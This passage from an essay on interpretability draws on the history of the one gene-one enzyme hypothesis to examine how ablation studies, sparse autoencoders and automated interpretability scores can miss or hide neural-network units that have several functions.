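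Restoring one name mover alone raised the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing that head alone lowered the margin by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. Subtracting the first number from the second gives −2.281, which is exactly the geneticists' ε, with the head as A and the rest of the model as B. The negative sign means that the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss when the head is removed.

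The heads that detect the repeated name had the opposite problem. Removing them one at a time showed that they mattered, but restoring them one at a time did almost nothing, because their output has no effect unless other heads are there to act on it. So neither experiment can give a complete list of the circuit's parts.

A researcher also can't identify a backup from its individual score. Four of the heads that Wang and colleagues classed as backups behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they contribute all along rather than compensating for a failure. Removing another supposed backup lowered performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were removed, so that head did compensate for their loss.

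Larger groups of heads also interact. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working, since removing them alone lowered the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them too restores some of the margin.

The size of the problem depends on the task and the prompts. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, removing heads and restoring them produced almost the same ranking of heads, with a correlation of 0.996. For the name task, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Using more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem, because an altered prompt that only swaps the two names reduces the interactions but also reduces the measured effects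 of some heads that the circuit needs.

### A stress test on models of cells

Some researchers have applied the same methods to models trained on biological data, where they can check the results against experiments on real cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ran 37 analyses on two such models, scGPT and Geneformer. Both were trained on measurements of each gene's activity in millions of individual cells. Biologists had hoped to use the models' attention patterns to identify which genes regulate which others.

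Kendiukhov tested whether the effects of individual components add up to the total effect of an intervention. Subtracting their sum from the total leaves nothing if the components act independently. To allow for noise, Kendiukhov then reduced the size of the remainder by 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if the total effect is 10, the individual effects sum to 2 and the standard error is 0.4, the remainder is 8 and the cautious estimate is about 7.2, or 72 per cent of the total.

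This estimate was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons, and its median was 72.5 per cent of the total effect. With interactions that large, a ranking of individual components means little. Kendiukhov could guarantee the order of only about 7 per cent of pairs of components, and of 0.3 per cent after tripling the allowance for interactions. Kendiukhov acknowledges that 16 comparisons across three tissues is a small sample. The estimate also ignores the sign of the remainder, so it can't distinguish redundant components from components that depend on each other. But the results from GPT-2 suggest that the problem isn't limited to models of cells.

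Another analysis looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their patterns matched known regulatory relationships, disabled the best matches, and tested how well the model predicted which genes would respond when experimenters silenced another gene. The score is the chance that the model ranks a gene that responded above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The intact model scored 0.704. Disabling the 50 best-matching heads lowered the score to 0.701, which was not a significant drop, but disabling 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697.

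Kendiukhov attributes this to redundancy, with the relevant information spread across the whole network, but the way the models were scored may explain it more simply. The intact model's 0.704 is the score for attention patterns in layer 13. If the damaged models were scored at the same layer, disabling anything after it could not have affected the result, which would explain why disabling every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. The patterns that best match known regulation are mostly in late layers, while the random heads would have come from all 18. The test is also a poor measure of what the model has learned about regulation, since ranking genes just by how much their activity varies scored 0.881.

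### Taking a distributed system apart

Someone who hopes to understand neural networks can reply that biologists worked out pyruvate dehydrogenase even though no single part of it does the whole job. They identified the three enzymes, determined which reaction each one carries out and described how the arms connect them. Biochemists had studied the complex's structure for decades before Škerlová and colleagues showed in detail how an arm fits into E2, but the division of the function among several parts was never what made the work difficult.

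Interactions can also help researchers find the parts. Costanzo and colleagues found that yeast genes with similar patterns of interaction tended to work in the same process or complex. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found that heads with similar jobs in the name circuit tend to interact with the rest of the model in similar ways. They recommend treating interactions as information about a circuit, not as an error to remove.

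The reply is weaker for systems that resemble height. Geneticists can name the urate transporters, but most of the measured heritability lies elsewhere in the genome. According to *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, researchers can't readily explain how most of the genetic variants they have linked to a trait affect it. The general process is easier to identify than every contributor. Yengo and colleagues found that identifying the biological pathways behind height required much smaller samples than identifying the genes and variants.

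Knowing a few important units is enough for some purposes. *Challenges in understanding common disease* points out that many genes influence cholesterol levels, yet statins lower those levels and reduce heart disease, and concludes that such complexity does "not preclude effective therapy". A doctor needs only one good place to intervene. Similarly, an engineer might change a model's behaviour through a few important components without knowing about the thousands that have slight effects, although an unknown backup could restore the behaviour.

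Finding every backup by testing every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models are far larger. Biochemists had an advantage because the parts of pyruvate dehydrogenase stick together. Škerlová and colleagues obtained the whole complex from a procedure designed to purify a different one, and could tell that its parts belonged together because they came out together. The heads of a circuit have no such physical bond, so researchers have to infer which ones belong together from how they behave.

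## Could the methods have shown that the assumption was false?

Davis could work out what *pyr-3* does only because its mutants stayed alive in the laboratory. Beadle and Tatum began by growing each culture on a rich medium, so if no nutrient could make up for a mutation, the mould died before anyone could examine it. In 1946 Max Delbrück, a physicist turned geneticist, argued that this might explain why the mutants fitted the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis so well. If a gene has two roles and the mould can't survive the loss of one of them, nobody will recover a mutant of that gene. As Davis tells it, Delbrück insisted that Beadle and Tatum's methods could not have falsified the hypothesis.

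Engineering & Science's *Norman H. Horowitz* (2005) reports that Werner Maas, a colleague of Horowitz at Caltech, remembered a more pointed version of the objection. In this version, the method might have found a small set of genes responsible for one enzyme each and missed a much larger set responsible for many.

### How many exceptions could the screen have hidden?

Suppose that half of all genes have one function and half have two, and that a nutrient can make up for each lost function with probability p, independently of the others. A mutant that has lost one function survives with probability p, and a mutant that has lost two survives with probability p². Mutants that lost two functions then make up p²/(p + p²) = p/(1 + p) of the survivors.

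| Chance that a nutrient can replace a function | Mutants that survive | Two-function genes among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 47% |
| 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 20% | 12% | 17% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% |

In the last row, a geneticist who examined every surviving mutant without error would conclude that 95 per cent of genes have one function, when the true figure is 50 per cent. But the bias is this severe only if nearly all mutants die. Delbrück's objection therefore depends on the share of mutants that the screen loses. Someone could in principle measure that share, but it is difficult because those mutants are dead.

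### Mutants that fail only in the warm

An accidental discovery led to a way around this problem. Horowitz recalls that researchers at Merck asked Beadle for mutant 299, which needs vitamin B6, and found that it could grow without the vitamin in a less acidic medium. Beadle's group wondered whether temperature might matter too, so they began incubating cultures at 35°C as well as the usual 25°C. They soon had mutants that needed a nutrient at only one of the two temperatures.

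In a temperature-sensitive mutant, the damaged gene works at low temperatures but not at high ones. A geneticist can keep the mutant alive at 25°C, whatever the gene does, and then warm it on a rich medium. If it still grows, the original screen would have kept a mutant in which that gene never worked; otherwise, the screen would have lost it.

The laboratory had collected a couple of dozen temperature-sensitive mutants of *Neurospora*, and about half of them failed to grow at the higher temperature even on the rich medium. Horowitz and Leupold then isolated 161 mutants of *E. coli* that grew on a minimal medium at 25°C but not at 40°C. Owen (2009), in *Norman Harold Horowitz*, reports that only 23 per cent of these failed to grow at 40°C on the rich medium.

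Both figures are too low to support the objection. In the model above, a survival rate of one half means that p is about 0.62, and two-function genes would still make up 38 per cent of the survivors. At the *E. coli* survival rate of 77 per cent, they would make up 46 per cent. If half of all genes had two unrelated functions, Beadle and Tatum should have found many mutants that needed two unrelated nutrients, but they found only a few. A lost mutant also does not necessarily count against the hypothesis. Its gene might have a single function that no nutrient can replace because the end product, such as a nucleic acid, is too large to enter the cell.

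The experiment could miss genes with several functions in one pathway, though, including the one Davis studied, *pyr-3*. He describes the mutants that a single amino acid or vitamin could rescue as monofunctional. By that standard *pyr-3* is monofunctional too, because both of its enzymes help to make pyrimidines and a dose of pyrimidine makes up for the loss of either or both. Histidine does the same for the three activities of *his-3*. Horowitz and Leupold had good evidence against a large hidden population of genes with unrelated functions, but much weaker evidence against genes with several functions in one pathway, the kind that was found later.

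Horowitz admitted to Maas that he had felt quite desperate before he thought of the temperature test. Delbrück had lost interest by the time the results were ready and did not come to the 1951 meeting to hear them.

### A much higher estimate

Temperature-sensitive mutants are also a selected sample. The sample can include a gene only if some mutation makes its product work at low temperatures but fail at higher ones, and perhaps many genes have no such mutation. In 1953 Atwood and Mukai published a count that did not depend on temperature.

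They used mould whose cells contain two genetically different kinds of nucleus. A nucleus with a lethal mutation can survive there because the other kind supplies whatever it lacks. Some of the mould's spores contain only one kind of nucleus, and one kind carries a marker that makes its colonies visibly different. If marked colonies stop appearing, the marked nuclei have acquired a lethal mutation, and the experimenter can test whether the colonies grow on a rich medium.

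In *Studies on the 'dispensability' of recessive lethals*, Curtis repeated the experiment with 19 spontaneous lethal mutations and could not rescue any of them. The sample is small, and a true rescue rate of up to about 15 per cent would still produce no rescues at least one time in twenty, but the result is clearly at odds with a rate of one half.

Atwood and Mukai explained the gap by proposing a class of genes that never yield temperature-sensitive mutants and whose functions no nutrient can replace. Horowitz, in *Irreparable mutants in Neurospora*, calculated that about 85 per cent of the mould's genes would have to belong to this class. If a rich medium could rescue half of the rest, the original screen would have lost about 92 per cent of mutants. In the model with two kinds of gene, this loss would reduce two-function genes from half of the total to about 12 per cent of the survivors,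 which makes Delbrück's objection a serious one.

Horowitz thought the experiment was at fault. Atwood and Mukai's marked nuclei already carried two mutations, one that distorted the mould's growth and one that stopped it making methionine, and the colonies had to grow on sorbose, a sugar not in the standard medium. A mutant that a rich medium would have saved in a healthy strain might die under those conditions. He proposed moving the mutations that had seemed unrecoverable into a normal strain and testing them without sorbose, and predicted that about half would be recoverable. That would have reduced the loss to about 46 per cent, close to his own figure for the mould.

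Later work on bacteria suggests that Horowitz underestimated how much the screen lost. In 2006 Tomoya Baba and colleagues tried to delete every gene of *E. coli* in turn and failed with about 300, presumably because the bacterium can't live without them even on a rich medium. Andrew Joyce and colleagues found about 120 more that it needs on a minimal medium but not on a rich one. So a rich medium makes up for the loss of fewer than 30 per cent of the genes that *E. coli* needs on a minimal one, compared with 77 per cent of the mutants in the 1951 experiment. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is a share of genes and the second a share of mutations. But even at the lower rate, two-function genes would make up about 29 per cent of the survivors in the model, so the screen probably didn't lose enough of them to make a common kind of gene look rare.

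### Lederberg's axiom

Even a survey that lost no mutants would have left open what a mutant can prove. Lederberg pointed out in *Comments on Gene-Enzyme Relationship* (1956) that nobody can test the function of a gene in isolation. A geneticist can only compare cells that differ in one gene. If those cells differ in several enzymes, the gene may have acted directly on all of them, on one, or on something else.

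Lederberg had studied a mutation in *E. coli* that affected at least three enzymes involved in fermenting lactose, maltose and glucose. Although this looks like a counterexample to Beadle, Lederberg said he would be the first to admit that the three effects came from some unknown primary disturbance.

*Salmonella* shows why a geneticist might reasonably say this. The bacterium swims with filaments called flagella, which it can build from either of two proteins, each with its own gene. Several other genes determine whether it builds flagella. Someone who knew nothing about flagella, and could only measure whether a cell produced the two proteins, would conclude that each of these other genes controls both proteins. In a sense each does, but through the single process of building flagella.

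He concluded that the idea that each gene has a single primary function is "the most effective axiom for ...", because it gives the experimenter one starting point to look for. But no experiment could rule out the theory until biologists knew how genes work. He also warned that advances in genetics might turn the theory into a definition that nobody could criticise.

Lederberg was too pessimistic about what mutants could show, since Davis later used them to separate the two functions of *pyr-3* without a full theory of the gene. But *pyr-3* would not have been an exception to "one gene, one enzyme" if Davis had followed Benzer's definition strictly and counted it as two genes.

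### Judging a unit by its strongest activations

Interpretability researchers can miss exceptions too. To label a neuron or a latent, they commonly collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. A neuron might respond to chess in 1,000 passages, with activations spread evenly between 5 and 10, and to cooking in 9,000, with activations spread evenly between 0 and 6. Its 20 strongest activations would all come from chess passages and be about 9.9 or higher. A researcher would call it a chess neuron, even though cooking accounted for 90 per cent of the passages that activate it and 78 per cent of its total activation.

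Researchers can easily avoid this mistake by drawing passages from the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did when they rated their latents. Goodfire's results suggest that the weaker activations often matter little, but researchers can't tell whether they matter without examining them.

The choice of texts can mislead in the same way. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron in the language model BERT can share one obvious theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues checked descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons written by OpenAI's language model. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how GPT-2 XL handled the concepts described.

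Anyone who goes back to look can still find the cooking passages, but an SAE can lose things more thoroughly. Whatever it can't express as a sum of a few directions goes into its reconstruction error and has no latent, label or score. This closely resembles the loss of Delbrück's dead mutants. The claim that "ninety per cent of latents are interpretable" therefore covers only what the SAE captured in its latents.

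The losses can be large. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million latents in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. This suggests that the errors aren't just random noise, which would fall in different places each time. It doesn't prove that what the SAEs miss breaks the one-to-one rule, because they may be missing rare monosemantic features, much as some of the lost mutants had only one function.

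### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

A screen can also fail by passing everything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this with Pythia language models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, in several ways, and trained SAEs on the resulting networks' activations. Then they ran the usual automatic pipeline, in which a language model describes each latent and a score measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active. In many settings, the latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations about as well.

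A likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. It scrambles each word into a list of numbers, but different words usually get different lists, so an SAE can find a direction that is active for "river" and for little else. The description "the word *river*" will be accurate, and the latent may even be monosemantic. But the network has learned nothing about rivers and does nothing useful with the direction, so we can't conclude from a high score that training produced units with one function each.

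Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such score with one from a random network and measuring how abstract the latents are. A latent that responds to "river", to "stream" and to a story about a canoe trip that uses neither word would be much harder to get from random weights.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. It compared ordinary SAEs with baselines in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns stayed close to random values, while the rest of the SAE trained as usual.

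| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A test provides little evidence that a unit is real if spurious units pass it almost as often as real ones. If 90 per cent of real units and 87 per cent of spurious ones pass, a researcher who began by thinking a unit equally likely to be real or spurious should put the chance that it is real at 51 per cent after it passes.

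These scores would have looked good whether latents had one function or several, so this criticism doesn't show that they have several. Delbrück made the same complaint about the mould experiments. Better evidence comes from measurements that are unlikely to look good by chance, such as whether a latent reappears across seeds. The recent studies of neurons also need controls, like the one that inneratom-ai ran on expert neurons.

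### When no result can count against the assumption

Lederberg also worried that the theory might turn into a definition. The same problem arises for features if each has one meaning by definition. A researcher who finds a latent that responds to both tax law and volcanoes can then train a larger dictionary and keep the assumption whatever the result. If the larger dictionary has separate latents for tax law and volcanoes, the researcher can say that the method worked. If it has five latents for volcanoes, they can say that the feature split into finer ones. If the original latent persists, they can say that the dictionary is still too small, or that tax law and volcanoes have something in common that nobody has noticed.

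Each of these explanations is sometimes correct. Together they cover every possible outcome, so no outcome can support the claim that networks are made of monosemantic features. Elhage and colleagues' working definition is a little better because it predicts that a large enough network will have a dedicated neuron for each feature. But it doesn't specify how large a network must be before the absence of such a neuron would count as a failure of the prediction.

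Research on the board game Othello shows how a researcher can use one of these explanations honestly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes were poor at distinguishing black discs from white ones, while non-linear probes did well. This looked like evidence against the idea that networks represent features as directions.

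Neel Nanda and colleagues replied in 2023 that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. The model plays both sides, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so no single direction can stand for "black". Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked very well.

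Without a further test, Nanda and colleagues' proposal would resemble Tatum and Beadle's assurance that further analysis would explain every awkward mutant. But Nanda and colleagues ran a test that the proposal could have failed. If the model uses these directions, pushing its activations along one of them should change which player it represents as owning a disc, and so which moves it treats as legal. The moves changed as predicted.

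Researchers can protect themselves in a similar way by deciding beforehand what would count as failure. They might fix the dictionary size, name the behaviours that a latent should and should not affect, and agree to record a latent as an exception if it has effects outside that list, even if someone later thinks of a concept that covers all its effects. They can still use Lederberg's axiom as a reason to look for a single function first, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

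### Tests with a known answer

Researchers have an advantage over Lederberg, because they can change one unit while a network is running and leave everything else alone. But an intervention usually tests only the function the researcher already has in mind. If switching off a latent for French stops a model from writing French, the latent plays some part in writing French. It may also play a part in writing about cheese, but the experiment won't show this unless someone also measures how the model writes about cheese.

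In 2024 Jing Huang and colleagues built RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether intervening on a unit changes one attribute of an entity without changing others. For example, an intervention meant to change the country in which a model places Paris should change its answers about the country but not its answers about the city's latitude. A unit scores well only if it passes both parts of the test. Even a test like this needs a baseline, because in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* the SAEs with random parts did as well at editing as the fully trained ones.

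The same paper includes a more direct check, which tested how many features an SAE would recover from artificial activations generated from a chosen set of features. The SAE accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 9 per cent of the features. This can happen if a few common features produce most of the variation. A researcher who saw only the first number would think the dictionary fairly complete. The test doesn't show whether SAEs recover a larger or smaller share of the features in real networks.

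Board games lie between artificial data and ordinary language. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello in 2024 and checked the latents against facts about the board, such as whether a knight stands on a particular square. The SAEs recovered many of these facts, but fewer than linear probes did. But this kind of check is only as good as the choice of concepts. Someone who checked an Othello model's latents against "black" and "white" would have wrongly rejected a good set of latents for "mine" and "theirs".

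Researchers could also test a method on exceptions they create themselves. Geneticists had to wait for a gene like *pyr-3* to turn up, but researchers can build a small network in which one chosen unit has two unrelated functions, and then see whether the method reports two. Suppose it does so in 30 of 100 such networks and never reports two functions for a unit that has only one. If it then finds two functions in 5 per cent of a language model's units, and the constructed units are similar enough to the real ones, the true figure is about 17 per cent.
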